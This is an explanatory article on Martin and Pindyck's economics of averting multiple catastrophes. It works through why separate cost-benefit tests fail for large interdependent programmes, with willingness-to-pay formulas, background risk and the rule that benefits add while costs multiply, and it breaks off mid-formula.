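# Deciding which of several catastrophes to avert when the value of averting each depends on the others

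## Why catastrophes cannot always be judged one at a time

Societies face several possible catastrophes at once, including pandemics, nuclear war, bioterrorism and extreme climate change, and averting any of them uses money that people could have spent on something else. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society cannot always choose which ones to avert by comparing the cost and benefit of each separately. Even if every estimate is correct, averting every catastrophe for which the benefit exceeds the cost can leave the society worse off than averting only some of them.

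### Costs, benefits and the value of a little more

Cost-benefit analysis compares what people gain from a public programme with what they give up for it. The United States government first used the method officially for flood and water projects under a 1936 law. A 1981 executive order extended it to all major federal regulation (Hoehn and Randall, 1985, *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*). Under this method, a programme is worth having if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off.

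Martin and Pindyck treat society as a single consumer and measure benefits and costs as shares of consumption. The benefit of averting a catastrophe is society's willingness to pay (WTP, written w), which is the largest share of consumption, now and forever, that it would give up to avert the catastrophe. The cost (τ) is the share that it must give up forever, as if through a permanent tax. If society would pay up to 5% and a programme to avert the catastrophe costs 2%, the programme looks worthwhile. The separate test is to judge each programme alone in this way and accept it whenever w exceeds τ.

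The trouble with the separate test arises because an extra hundred dollars a month means more to someone living on five hundred than to someone living on five thousand. The extra welfare from one more unit of consumption, called marginal utility, is higher when people are poorer. The number η, known as risk aversion, determines how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Halving someone's consumption doubles their marginal utility if η is 1 and quadruples it if η is 2. The usual formula for the welfare from consumption C is C^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of C when η is exactly 1. The formula gives negative numbers when η is above 1, which is harmless because only the ranking matters, and −4 still ranks above −5.

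Nobody knows the right value of η, and much will depend on it. Martin and Pindyck cite work in finance and macroeconomics that puts it between 2 and 5, or higher. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, describe a wider spread. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics used 1, several of its critics preferred 2 to 4, and an analysis of survey data on happiness produced an estimate just above 1. Part of the disagreement arises because η represents both people's dislike of risk and how much they mind inequality, whether between rich and poor or between the present and the future.

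### When a programme is too big for the usual method

Most public programmes, such as a dam that protects one valley from floods, are marginal, meaning they are too small to change how rich a society is. An analyst can value such a programme by multiplying the gain in consumption by marginal utility at its present level, because the programme will hardly change marginal utility. A non-marginal programme is large enough to change total consumption, and so the value of everything else. Dietz and Hepburn calculate the error from treating such a programme as marginal. A one-off benefit worth 10% of consumption is overvalued by about 5% if η is 1 and by about 10% if η is 2.

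That is an error about one programme. With two, there is a further complication, which Martin and Pindyck set out by writing welfare W as a function of the resources e₁ and e₂ that go into each:

W(e₁, e₂) ≈ W(0, 0) + e₁W₁ + e₂W₂ + ½e₁²W₁₁ + ½e₂²W₂₂ + e₁e₂W₁₂

Here W₁ is the welfare from the first unit of spending on programme 1, and W₁₂ is how much W₁ changes as spending on programme 2 rises. If both programmes are tiny, every term that multiplies two of the e's together is negligible. That leaves e₁W₁ and e₂W₂, which each concern only one programme, so the separate test gives the right answer. If the programmes are large, the last term also matters. It involves both programmes, so the value of programme 1 depends on whether programme 2 goes ahead.

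Two programmes can affect each other's value even if they have nothing physical in common. Some policies interact directly, as when rules to save fuel conflict with rules to protect passengers in the design of a car. But programmes against pandemics and nuclear terrorism are connected even without such an interaction, because both are paid for out of the same consumption and both affect how rich or poor people will be later.

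### Two catastrophes, worked through

Martin and Pindyck's simplest example of this has two dates, today and later. Consumption today is 1. Two catastrophes will certainly strike at the later date unless society averts them, and each halves consumption. Later consumption is therefore 1 if society averts both, ½ if it averts one, and ¼ if it averts neither. To avert a catastrophe, society gives up the same share of consumption at both dates. Risk aversion η is 2, so the welfare from consumption C is −1/C. Total welfare is the sum over the two dates, with no discounting.

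If society does nothing, welfare is −1 today and −4 later, for a total of −5. Each WTP in the example is the most society could pay without ending up worse off than if it had done nothing.

Suppose it averts one catastrophe and pays a share w. It consumes 1 − w today and half of that later, so welfare is −(1 + 2)/(1 − w), or −3/(1 − w). This equals −5 when 1 − w is 3/5, so the WTP to avert one catastrophe, with the other still to come, is 40%.

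If it averts both, it consumes 1 − w at both dates and welfare is −2/(1 − w). This equals −5 when 1 − w is 2/5, so the WTP to avert both is 60%.

Finally, in a world with only one catastrophe, doing nothing gives −1 − 2 = −3, and averting the catastrophe gives −2/(1 − w). The two are equal when 1 − w is 2/3, so the WTP is 33%.

### Why the second catastrophe makes the first more worth averting

The catastrophe destroys the same fraction of consumption in both worlds, but society would pay 40% to avert it when another is coming and only 33% when it stands alone. Background risk, meaning the danger from all the catastrophes other than the one being valued, has raised the WTP.

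A catastrophe that hits an already damaged economy destroys less consumption, but it takes that consumption from much poorer people, to whom each unit matters more. On its own, the catastrophe reduces consumption from 1 to ½, a loss of ½. If the other catastrophe has already happened, it reduces consumption from ½ to ¼, a loss of only ¼. Yet this smaller loss reduces welfare twice as much, by 2 (from −2 to −4) rather than 1 (from −1 to −2).

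The second effect is larger only because η is above 1. When η is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, and the WTP in this example is 29% with or without the other catastrophe. When η is below 1, the first effect is larger and background risk lowers the WTP. The argument over η therefore matters, because someone who thinks η is about 1 has little reason to expect background risk to raise the WTP.

In the two-date example, averting one catastrophe makes averting the other worth less because people expect to be less poor when the other arrives. Their attitude to risk doesn't change, since η stays at 2 throughout, and nothing is uncertain, since both catastrophes would definitely happen if not averted. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), a summary for general readers, instead explains the result through society's appetite for risk.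 It says that society, relieved once the threat of catastrophic climate change is gone, will pay less for a defence against asteroids, although the asteroids are as dangerous as before. The summary is right that society will pay less, but explaining this through "risk" can mislead.

### Why the sums do not add up

Averting each catastrophe on its own is worth 40% of consumption, but averting both is worth 60%, not 80%. If society paid 80%, it would live on a fifth of its former consumption at both dates, and its welfare would be −10, twice as bad as if it let both catastrophes happen.

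Most of the gap arises because giving up consumption makes each further unit harder to part with. Once society has given up 40% of its consumption, marginal utility is nearly three times as high as it was. Society might give up another 40% of what is left, but the total would then be 64% of the original, not 80%. The remaining four points of the gap come from background risk. Each 40% figure assumed that the other catastrophe would still strike, which raised the value of averting this one. If society averts both, that assumption is false for both figures, and the extra value disappears.

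As the list of catastrophes grows, the amounts a society would be willing to pay to avert each one separately can add up to more than it could spend. Martin and Pindyck note that the total could reach 110% of national income.

### How two good programmes make a bad pair

If each programme costs 35% of consumption, both pass the separate test, because the WTP for each is 40%. The second 35% comes out of what is left after the first, so paying for both reduces consumption to 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42, of its original level.

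| Society averts | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one catastrophe is best, although averting both is better than averting neither. The first programme lowers welfare today by 0.54 and raises later welfare by 0.92, because it rescues people who would otherwise live on a quarter of today's consumption. The second lowers welfare today by a further 0.83, more than the first, because it taxes people who have already paid for the first. It raises later welfare by only 0.71, because the people it helps are no longer so poor.

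The WTPs lead to the same conclusion. After averting one catastrophe, society would give up at most (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 33%, of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% cost. This 33% equals the WTP for a catastrophe that stands alone, because the second catastrophe does stand alone once society has averted the first.

Using a WTP of 33% would not fix the separate test. Both programmes would then fail, so society would avert neither, and welfare would be −5, the worst result in the table. The test gives the wrong answer with either figure because the two programmes are identical. A test applied to each alone must accept both or reject both, but the right answer is to accept one and reject the other.

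Martin and Pindyck stop at a cost of 35%, but under their formulas, a higher cost can make carrying out both programmes worse than doing nothing. At 38%, each programme is still worth carrying out on its own, because it raises welfare from −5 to −4.84. Carrying out both lowers welfare to −5.20.

These programmes are deliberately exaggerated, as no government proposes to spend 35% of consumption forever on anything. The separate test is fine for one or two programmes that cost a fraction of a percent. But Martin and Pindyck point out that many small programmes together can change total consumption as much as a few large ones.

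### Where the idea came from

Economists had known for decades that large projects are hard to evaluate. In 1972 Partha Dasgupta, Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin wrote United Nations guidelines for evaluating projects in developing countries. They admitted that their method assumed a project's benefits were small relative to total consumption, and they wondered whether an evaluator who ignored this would make "serious errors". According to Dietz and Hepburn, the three went no further than a rough calculation using the welfare formula −10,000/c, which has the same curvature, η = 2, as the one in the example with two catastrophes.

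Ian Little and James Mirrlees published the other standard manual of the period in 1974, and restated its method in *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On* (1990). The method allowed for the price changes that a large project causes. It also adjusted a project's value for how its profits move with national income, using a risk aversion of 2. A project that pays off mainly when the country is poor gets a bonus, for the same reason that background risk raises WTP. Little and Mirrlees thought the adjustment would usually be small, because most countries' incomes do not vary much over a decade or so. That reasoning works for roads and steel mills, but would not for a country that faced losing half its consumption.

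Another worry was the number of programmes being evaluated. Hoehn and Randall observed that analysts typically split a complex policy into parts, often assign the parts to separate research teams, and add up the results. They concluded that this usually overstates the total benefit and gets the priorities wrong. In a study of freight regulation that they cite, the conventional approach misstated the net effect by 300 to 400 percent. They developed the argument in a 1989 article, *Too Many Proposals Pass the Benefit Cost Test*.

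The study of background risk developed separately, in the theory of individual choice. In *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, Gollier and Pratt (1996) asked when bearing one risk makes a person more cautious about another, unrelated risk. They called this tendency risk vulnerability and worked out which welfare formulas imply it. A risk-vulnerable person who takes on a gamble that offers no gain on average will hold fewer risky investments. The background risk in Martin and Pindyck's model is harsher because it makes people poorer on average, and much of its effect comes from that loss rather than from the uncertainty.

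Dietz and Hepburn were the first to measure in detail the errors that marginal methods cause in valuing climate and energy projects. They used William Nordhaus's DICE, a standard computer model of the climate and the economy, to value a plan to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million over two centuries. With η at 0.5, the usual method missed the true value by about $25 trillion, or 30%. With η at 1, the error was much smaller in dollars, but two of the three usual ways of setting the discount rate made the plan look like a loss when it was worth carrying out. Dietz and Hepburn warn against relying on such narrow margins in a model this uncertain. They found a similar problem on a smaller scale with a hydroelectric dam in Laos, whose construction costs were about 10% of the country's annual consumption. For η between 3 and 3.75, the usual method could give the wrong answer on whether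 to build it.

Dietz and Hepburn, however, were valuing one project at a time. Martin and Pindyck credit this earlier work and say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study how to choose among a set of large projects. Given a list of catastrophes, with a WTP and a cost for each, they ask which ones society should avert. If five programmes each pass the separate test, it may be best to carry out only three, and not necessarily the three with the highest ratios of benefit to cost. They therefore propose a rule for scoring combinations of programmes instead of single ones. The rule applies to catastrophes that leave people alive but poorer. Human extinction, which would leave nobody to feel the loss, needs a different treatment.

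## Measuring what it is worth to avert each catastrophe

The two-date example fixed in advance when each catastrophe would strike and how much it would destroy. Real catastrophes come at unknown times, vary in size and can happen more than once. Martin and Pindyck therefore value them in a model that runs indefinitely from today. Its formula for WTP needs only five inputs besides the list of other threats: how often the catastrophe strikes, how much it typically destroys, how fast the economy grows, how heavily society discounts the future, and how averse it is to risk.

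### An economy that grows until something goes wrong

Consumption per person starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g, which Martin and Pindyck set at 2% a year in their numerical work. Each type of catastrophe strikes at random at its own arrival rate λ. An arrival rate of 0.02 means one catastrophe every fifty years on average, but the chance is the same every year, however long ago the last one struck. A catastrophe of one type doesn't change the chance of any other type.

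A catastrophe multiplies consumption by a surviving share z, between 0 and 1. Growth then resumes at the old rate from the lower level, so the loss is permanent. If one catastrophe leaves 80% of consumption and another leaves 90% of the remainder, people have 72% of what they would otherwise have had.

The welfare from consumption C is C^(1−η)/(1−η), as in the two-date example. Society discounts future welfare at a rate δ, again 2% a year, so welfare 35 years from now counts about half as much as welfare today. Total welfare is the discounted sum over all future dates, averaged over all possible outcomes.

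The share of consumption that survives, z, varies from one catastrophe to the next. In their numerical work, Martin and Pindyck use a power distribution, in which the chance that z is below x is x^β. The average surviving share is β/(β+1), so a larger β means a milder catastrophe. If β is 5, catastrophes leave five-sixths of consumption on average, and one in 32 leaves less than half.

Some evidence supports this shape. Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, examined 99 occasions since 1870 on which consumption in one of 24 countries fell by about 10% or more, many of them during the world wars and the Great Depression. A single power distribution fitted the smaller falls but clearly understated the frequency of the largest. When they fitted a separate exponent to the largest falls, it was about 4, which corresponds to a β of 4. Brzeziński (2013),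 in *Relative risk aversion and power-law distribution of macroeconomic disasters*, replicated their results with more data. Martin and Pindyck use one β for each threat and choose it to match the average loss, so they may understate the chance of the worst outcomes.

### From random consumption to expected welfare

The model has to average welfare over infinitely many possible futures. Martin and Pindyck do this with the cumulant-generating function, which Martin had used in *Consumption-Based Asset Pricing with Higher Cumulants* (2013) to study how rare disasters affect share and bond prices.

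The function is simpler than its name. Take consumption one year from now, raise it to some power θ, average the result over everything that could happen during the year, and take the logarithm:

κ(θ) = log E[C₁^θ]

Here E stands for the average. Since every year in the model has the same prospects, κ(θ) is also the constant rate at which the average of C^θ grows. If θ is 1, it is the growth rate of average consumption. For welfare, the relevant θ is 1−η. When η is 2, θ is −1, and κ(−1) is the growth rate of the average of 1/C, a measure of hardship that doubles when consumption halves.

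The cumulant-generating function accounts for the mean and variance of growth, and also for how lopsided growth is and how extreme its worst outcomes are. A more familiar approach uses only the mean and variance, which Martin shows can be badly wrong when there are disasters. In his main example, investors demand an extra 5.7% a year for holding risky assets instead of safe ones. An approximation based on only the mean and variance gives 1.6%, because it leaves out the lopsidedness and the extreme outcomes.

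Two things move the average of C^(1−η). When η is above 1, economic growth reduces it at the rate g(η−1). Catastrophes push it up. Each one multiplies C^(1−η) by z^(1−η), and under the power distribution the average of that multiplier is β/(β+1−η), which is an increase of (η−1)/(β+1−η). Multiplying this increase by the arrival rate gives what threat i adds each year:

aᵢ = λᵢ(η−1)/(βᵢ+1−η)

Discounting reduces the weight on future welfare at the further rate δ. Without catastrophes, the discounted average of C^(1−η) would therefore shrink at the rate

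R = δ + g(η−1)

With catastrophes it shrinks more slowly, at the rate R − Σa, where Σa is the sum of the a's for every threat that society faces. A stream that starts at 1 and shrinks at a constant rate r adds up to 1/r, so expected welfare is

W = 1/[(1−η)(R − Σa)]

### The formula for WTP

Averting catastrophe i takes aᵢ out of the sum. Paying a share w of consumption forever multiplies consumption by 1−w at every date, and so multiplies welfare by (1−w)^(1−η). The WTP is the share at which these two changes cancel out:

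(1−wᵢ)^(1−η) / (R − Σa + aᵢ) = 1/(R − Σa)

Multiplying both sides by R − Σa + aᵢ and subtracting 1 gives

Bᵢ = (1−wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 = aᵢ/(R − Σa)

The scaled benefit Bᵢ is WTP converted into welfare terms. It is the proportion by which welfare would worsen if society gave up the share wᵢ of consumption and got nothing in return. Converting Bᵢ back into a share of consumption gives wᵢ = 1 − (1+Bᵢ)^(−1/(η−1)).

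### One case: a mega-virus

Among other threats, Martin and Pindyck consider a mega-virus, a pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza, which infected roughly a fifth of the world's population and killed 3 to 5%. They assume that the next such pandemic would kill 3.5% of people, which they treat as equivalent to a 17.5% fall in consumption, using a conversion from deaths to lost consumption that they develop in separate work. That implies a β of 4.7, which they round up to 5. They set the arrival rate at 0.02, or roughly a 20% chance in the next ten years. This rate is a judgement, because they found many writers who called a major pandemic likely but none who gave a probability.

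Suppose first that the virus is the only threat and that η is 2. Each outbreak raises 1/C by a quarter on average, and there are 0.02 outbreaks a year, so a is 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.005. R is 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.04. The discounted average of 1/C therefore shrinks at 3.5% a year with the virus and at 4% without it. Over all future time, hardship adds up to 1/0.035, or 28.6, with the virus, and to 1/0.04, or 25, without it. If the virus were averted, society could give up consumption until hardship rose from 25 to 28.6. It would then keep 0.035/0.04, or 87.5%, of its consumption, so the WTP is 12.5%.

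The rounding of β matters a little even here. With the unrounded 4.7, the WTP would be about 13.5%.

Martin and Pindyck's list has six other threats, including a climate catastrophe and earthquakes. Their a's total 0.0086, so adding them raises Σa to 0.0136 and lowers the denominator from 0.035 to 0.0264. The scaled benefit of averting the virus then rises from 0.143 to 0.189, and the WTP rises to 15.9%, the figure Martin and Pindyck report.

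### How the other threats get into the answer

The virus is the same in both calculations, with an a of 0.005. Only the denominator changed, because it includes every threat that society faces, which is how background risk enters the formula.

The denominator is the rate at which the weight on future losses declines. Discounting raises this rate, and so does growth, because a loss reduces welfare less when it falls on richer people. Other catastrophes lower the rate by keeping future people poorer than growth alone would have left them. Background risk therefore acts like a lower discount rate. For example, a virus that strikes in sixty years counts for more if other catastrophes may already have made the people it hits poorer.

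The calculation should also include threats that no programme can avert, since they too make people poorer. Martin and Pindyck note that their method can include these threats, along with ordinary economic fluctuations, without any change in its structure.

The size of the effect depends heavily on η. Martin and Pindyck give the two figures for the virus alongside the other threats at η = 2 and η = 4, and the rest of the table follows from their formulas.

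| Risk aversion (η) | WTP if the virus is the only threat | WTP with the six other threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 30.9% |

The other threats don't change the WTP at η = 1, as in the two-date example, but they more than double it at η = 4.

The middle column falls and then rises as η increases. Martin and Pindyck point out, in a 2014 version of their paper, that greater risk aversion has two opposing effects on how much people would pay to avert a pandemic. A higher η raises the amount by giving more weight to the worst outcomes, and lowers it by giving less weight to losses in the future, when growth will have made people richer. For a virus on its own, the second effect is stronger until η is somewhere near 3.

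In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) later estimated the value of averting pandemics against a different background risk, that of large economic contractions, and counted deaths directly. They again found that society would give up more than 10% of consumption to eliminate the threat, and that much of this was due to the background risk. The two results share most of their assumptions, so the second tests the inputs more than the model.

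### When expected welfare does not exist

All of this requires expected welfare to be a finite number, which it is only if two conditions hold.

First, β must be greater than η−1 for every threat. The chance that a catastrophe leaves less than a share x of consumption shrinks like x^β as x gets smaller, while the hardship of living on x grows like x^(1−η). If β is above η−1, the chance shrinks faster than the hardship grows, and the average hardship is finite. Otherwise it is infinite, however rare the catastrophe is. Martin and Pindyck's climate catastrophe has a β of 4 and arrives once in 250 years on average, but it alone makes expected welfare minus infinity for anyone whose η is 5. Barro and Jin found the same limit in their study of share returns, where the extra return on shares is finite only if the exponent of the largest disasters exceeds risk aversion.

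The second condition is that R must exceed Σa. If it does not, catastrophes increase hardship at least as fast as growth and discounting shrink it, and the sum over future dates never settles on a finite total. This can fail even if every single catastrophe is moderate. With η at 2 and both g and δ at 2%, the 2014 version works out some limits for an economy that faces only one threat:

- A catastrophe that destroys a quarter of consumption on average must strike less than once every 12.5 years.
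- If it destroys 40% on average, it must strike less than once every 50 years.
- If it strikes every 25 years, it must destroy less than a third of consumption on average, or less than a quarter if society does not discount future welfare at all.

Martin and Pindyck consider these limits reasonable for most catastrophes that people worry about, but the limits tighten as more threats are included, because each one adds to the same sum. With all seven of their threats, Σa exceeds R once η is just above 4.3. They cite a range for η that goes up to 5 or more, so the model gives no result for part of that range.

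The formula's answers are also hard to believe shortly before that point. As Σa approaches R, the denominator approaches zero and the WTP to avert each threat approaches 100%, even for trivial ones. Society would pay 1.1% of consumption to avert earthquakes if η is 2, 2.0% if η is 4, and about 10% if η is 4.3. Earthquakes are no more destructive when η is 4.3 than when it is 2, and the 10% figure mostly reflects how close the other threats have brought Σa to R.

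### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every catastrophe can happen again and again. For pandemics and nuclear terrorism that seems right, but Martin and Pindyck themselves say that a climate catastrophe might reasonably happen only once. The 2014 version derives the WTP for a threat that strikes at most once and is the only one society faces:

w = 1 − [1 + (λ/(λ+R)) × (η−1)/(β+1−η)]^(−1/(η−1))

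The fraction λ/(λ+R) is the average discount society applies to a single event at an unknown date. For the mega-virus on its own, this formula gives 7.7% instead of 12.5%. The gap is widest for frequent threats. In Martin and Pindyck's example, a catastrophe destroys a quarter of consumption on average. At an arrival rate of 0.02, the WTP is 14.3% if it can happen only once and 25% if it can recur. Doubling the arrival rate doubles the second figure to 50% but raises the first only to 20%, because it only brings the single event forward. The assumption hardly matters for the climate catastrophe, which is rare. Its WTP on its own is 2.9% if it can happen only once and 3.3% if it can recur.

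A constant arrival rate is harder to defend for a climate catastrophe because, as Martin and Pindyck concede, the danger is more likely to rise over time. They hold λ fixed because the WTP is then the same share of consumption at every date, which keeps the formula short. Tsur and Zemel, in *Coping with Multiple Catastrophic Threats*, drop this assumption and let the danger respond to policy, so that years of gradual effort can lower the risk.

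The assumption that losses are permanent probably makes some WTPs too high. Barro and Jin report that Emi Nakamura and colleagues found that, on average, only half of the fall in consumption during an economic disaster lasts. The rest comes back in a few years of unusually fast growth. This matters most for threats such as terrorism, where Martin and Pindyck expect most of the damage to come from disrupted trade, and less for the mega-virus, where most of the harm is deaths.

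Omitting slower growth has the opposite effect. In the model, a catastrophe lowers the level of consumption but not its growth rate, whereas some climate economists, including Pindyck, have studied warming that slows growth. If η is 2, cutting g from 2% to 1.5% reduces R by 0.005, exactly the amount the mega-virus adds to Σa. Permanently losing half a percentage point of growth would therefore be as bad as living with the whole threat of the virus.

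The same arithmetic shows that background risk raises WTP only because society gives up consumption. If it gave up growth instead, it would accept a cut from 2% to 1.5% to be rid of the virus, whether it faced no other threats or six, because the cut and the virus change the denominator by the same amount whatever else is in it. Martin and Pindyck credit a referee with noticing that the separate test would work if both benefits and costs took this form. They keep to shares of consumption because they think it much less reasonable to describe the cost of a programme as a loss of growth. A vaccine factory or border checks need money every year, and a permanent tax on consumption describes that better than a loss of growth, which would leave the economy further behind each year.

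## Comparing programmes together: benefits add and costs multiply

A society that faces ten catastrophes has 1,024 combinations of programmes to choose from, including doing nothing. The WTP for each catastrophe isn't enough to choose among them, because it is calculated as if all the others will still strike. Martin and Pindyck therefore give each combination a single score, calculated from each programme's scaled benefit B and a matching figure for its cost.

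### How benefits add

If society averts nothing, the discounted average of C^(1−η) shrinks at the rate R − Σa, where each a is what one threat contributes. Averting one catastrophe takes its a out of the sum, and averting several takes out all of theirs. Call the set of averted catastrophes S, and the WTP for the whole set w_S. The steps that gave B for one catastrophe now give

(1−w_S)^(1−η) − 1 = (sum of the a's in S)/(R − Σa)

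The denominator is the same as for each catastrophe alone, so the scaled benefit of averting the whole set is the sum of the individual B's. Martin and Pindyck call this Result 1.

The mega-virus and nuclear terrorism are two of the threats on the paper's list. If η is 2, the scaled benefit is 0.189 for averting the mega-virus and 0.095 for averting nuclear terrorism, so it is 0.284 for averting both. That corresponds to a WTP of 22.1% of consumption, less than the 24.5% from adding the separate WTPs of 15.9% and 8.6%. The scaled benefits add up although the WTPs don't, because scaled benefits measure welfare rather than consumption.

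This addition depends on the model's assumptions that threats arrive independently and that each contributes its own amount to a single rate. It fails in the two-date example, where B is 0.67 for averting one catastrophe and 1.5 for averting both, rather than the 1.33 that adding would give.

### How costs multiply

As in the two-date example, each programme takes its share of whatever the others have left, so paying for two leaves (1−τ₁)(1−τ₂) of consumption. The scaled cost of a programme is

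K = (1−τ)^(1−η) − 1

which is the proportion by which paying for it would worsen welfare if it achieved nothing. Paying for two useless programmes would multiply the badness of society's situation by (1+K₁)(1+K₂).

Averting the catastrophes in S raises the rate at which hardship shrinks from R − Σa to (R − Σa)(1 + ΣB), where ΣB now covers only the programmes carried out. Total hardship is therefore divided by 1 + ΣB and multiplied by 1 + K for every programme. The best set is the one that maximises

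V = (1 + ΣB) / [product of (1 + K)]

This is Result 2, which Martin and Pindyck summarise as "benefits add, costs multiply". Doing nothing scores 1. When η is 2, a score of 1.25 is worth as much as 25% more consumption at every date.

Taking logarithms makes it easier to see where the separate test goes wrong:

log V = log(1 + ΣB) − Σ log(1 + K)

Each programme now has a fixed cost, log(1+K), whatever else society does. But the benefits are summed inside a logarithm, which flattens as the sum grows, so each programme adds less benefit alongside others than it would alone. If ΣB is small, log(1 + ΣB) is close to ΣB and the formula becomes roughly the sum of B − K. Each programme can then be judged alone, by whether B exceeds K. Martin and Pindyck stress that the total must be small for this to work, not just each individual B.

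### The hurdle for a second programme

Suppose society will certainly carry out programme 1. Adding programme 2 raises the score if

(1 + B₁ + B₂) / [(1+K₁)(1+K₂)] > (1 + B₁)/(1 + K₁)

Cancelling 1 + K₁ and multiplying out leaves B₂ > K₂(1 + B₁), or

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

The separate test requires only that B₂/K₂ exceed 1. The right-hand side here is the hurdle that B₂/K₂ must exceed, given what else society will do. With more programmes, the hurdle for each is 1 plus the B's of all the others. Each programme raises the hurdle for the rest, so the programmes are substitutes, meaning that carrying out one makes another less worthwhile.

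The cost of programme 1 has dropped out, so the hurdle would be just as high if programme 1 were free. The hurdle rises because programme 1 has removed some of the background risk that made catastrophe 2 so worth averting. Dividing B₂ by 1 + B₁ gives a₂/(R − Σa + a₁), which is exactly the scaled benefit of programme 2 in a world without catastrophe 1. Martin and Pindyck instead explain the rise by saying that averting catastrophe 1 uses up consumption and so makes the second tax more painful. It does, but people who have already paid the first tax also gain more from whatever programme 2 protects, in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel.

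In Martin and Pindyck's example, η is 3. Society would pay 60% of consumption to avert catastrophe 1, at a cost of 20%, and 20% to avert catastrophe 2, at a cost of 10%. Both programmes easily pass the separate test. B₁ is 5.25, B₂ is 0.56 and K₂ is 0.23, so programme 2's ratio, B₂/K₂, is 2.4, which is below the hurdle of 6.25.

| Society averts | Score V |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| Only catastrophe 2 | 1.27 |
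| Only catastrophe 1 | 4.00 |
| Both | 3.53 |

Society should not avert catastrophe 2. It would pay 20% of its consumption to do so while catastrophe 1 remains, but only about 4% of its remaining consumption once catastrophe 1 is gone, and the programme costs 10%. Averting both would be as bad as averting only catastrophe 1 and then losing 6% of consumption forever.

Averting catastrophe 2 has no single value. Hoehn and Randall found the same problem with regulations, and concluded that an analyst can either value a whole policy at once or value its parts in sequence, assuming each time that the earlier parts are in place. Every order gives the same total, but the value of each part depends on its place in the order. Here the total is 61.7% of consumption. If catastrophe 1 comes first, averting it accounts for 60 percentage points and averting catastrophe 2 adds 1.7. In the opposite order,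 averting catastrophe 2 accounts for 20 points and averting catastrophe 1 adds 41.7. Separate studies of the two would report 60 and 20, and neither study would show any sign of error.

### Many small programmes

Few real programmes are worth 60% of consumption, but a long list of small ones can raise the hurdle just as far. Martin and Pindyck imagine a large number of identical threats, each with a WTP of 2% and a cost of 1.5%. Averting m of them scores (1 + mB)/(1+K)^m, which is highest when

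m = 1/log(1+K) − 1/B

| Risk aversion (η) | B | K | Number to avert | Consumption given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 17 | 22.7% |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 9 | 12.7% |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 6 | 8.7% |

(For η = 4, Martin and Pindyck print a K of 0.031, which is the value for η = 3. Their formula gives 0.046, and their answer of six is correct.)

The ratio B/K is about 1.34 in every row. The hurdle starts at 1 and rises by B with each programme, so at η = 2 it takes 17 programmes to rise by the margin of 0.34. At η = 4 each programme raises the hurdle three times as much, and society stops after six. For small programmes, B is roughly (η−1)w and K is roughly (η−1)τ, so an analyst can compare the ordinary ratio of WTP to cost with a hurdle of about 1 + (η−1) times the total WTP of the other programmes.

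Undertaking a few programmes too many does little harm, but undertaking far too many does a lot. At η = 2, the best score is 1.04, reached with 17 programmes, which together are worth about 4% of consumption. Undertaking 38 or more would leave society worse off than doing nothing, even though each programme passes the separate test.

The calculation fixes the WTP at 2%, so it doesn't matter how many threats there are beyond the number worth averting. Martin and Pindyck point out that this is slightly artificial, because unaverted threats are background risk and a longer list would raise the WTP for each. Suppose instead that the arrival rate and size of each threat stay fixed, η is 2, growth and discounting are both 2%, and the WTP is 2% when there are 50 threats. Their formulas then imply that society should avert 17 threats and live with 33. If there were 60 such threats, the WTP for each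 would rise to 2.5%, and society should avert 27 and again live with 33. Whether to add another programme depends on how much danger would remain, so society should keep averting threats until the remaining danger is low enough to tolerate.

Hoehn and Randall had proved a more general version of the problem without assuming any particular welfare formula. Suppose there is always another programme that looks worth at least some fixed amount when an analyst values it alone. The sum of the separate values then grows without limit, but people can't pay more in total than the economy contains. If each programme looks worth at least 2% of everything the economy has, the separate values must overstate the total once there are more than fifty. They also showed that, when programmes have real costs, a long enough list will include some that look beneficial but do harm. Their theorem doesn't establish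 how long the list must be before these errors appear. In Martin and Pindyck's model, adding up separate WTPs overstates the total from the second programme on.

### How small programmes crowd out a large one

Now add one large catastrophe, with scaled benefit B and scaled cost K, to many small ones with b and k. Society could get the same benefit as the large programme provides by carrying out B/b extra small ones. In the logarithmic version of the score, the large programme costs log(1+K) and the small ones cost (B/b) × log(1+k). The large programme is therefore worth carrying out only if

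B/log(1+K) > b/log(1+k)

Martin and Pindyck reach the same condition by optimising the number of small programmes with and without the large one. It holds as long as there are enough small threats that society chooses among them in both cases.

In their example, η is 4 and each small threat has a WTP of 1%. Considered alone, a large programme that costs 5% of consumption needs a WTP above 5%. When small programmes are also available, the large one needs a WTP above 8.7% if each small one costs 0.5%, and above 15% if each costs 0.25%. A large programme can therefore be worth almost three times its cost and still be a mistake, because the same money would do more good if spent on the small programmes.

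The effect is this strong only because there are so many cheap programmes. Without the large programme, society would avert about 34 small threats in one case and about 100 in the other. If there were just five small threats, each costing 0.5% to avert, society would avert all of them and the large programme would need a WTP of 5.7%. Crowding out is therefore a reason to check what other programmes are available before paying for a large one, but a handful of cheap programmes is only a weak reason to reject it.

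### Why separate tests work when η is 1

With logarithmic utility, the separate test gives the right answer however large the programmes are and however many there are. Martin and Pindyck call this Result 5. A catastrophe multiplies consumption by some surviving share, and a tax multiplies it by 1 − τ. The logarithm turns both into subtractions, so the welfare effect of each no longer depends on how much consumption there was to begin with. Summed over all future dates, the net gain from a set of programmes is

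(1/δ) × Σ log[(1−τ)/(1−w)]

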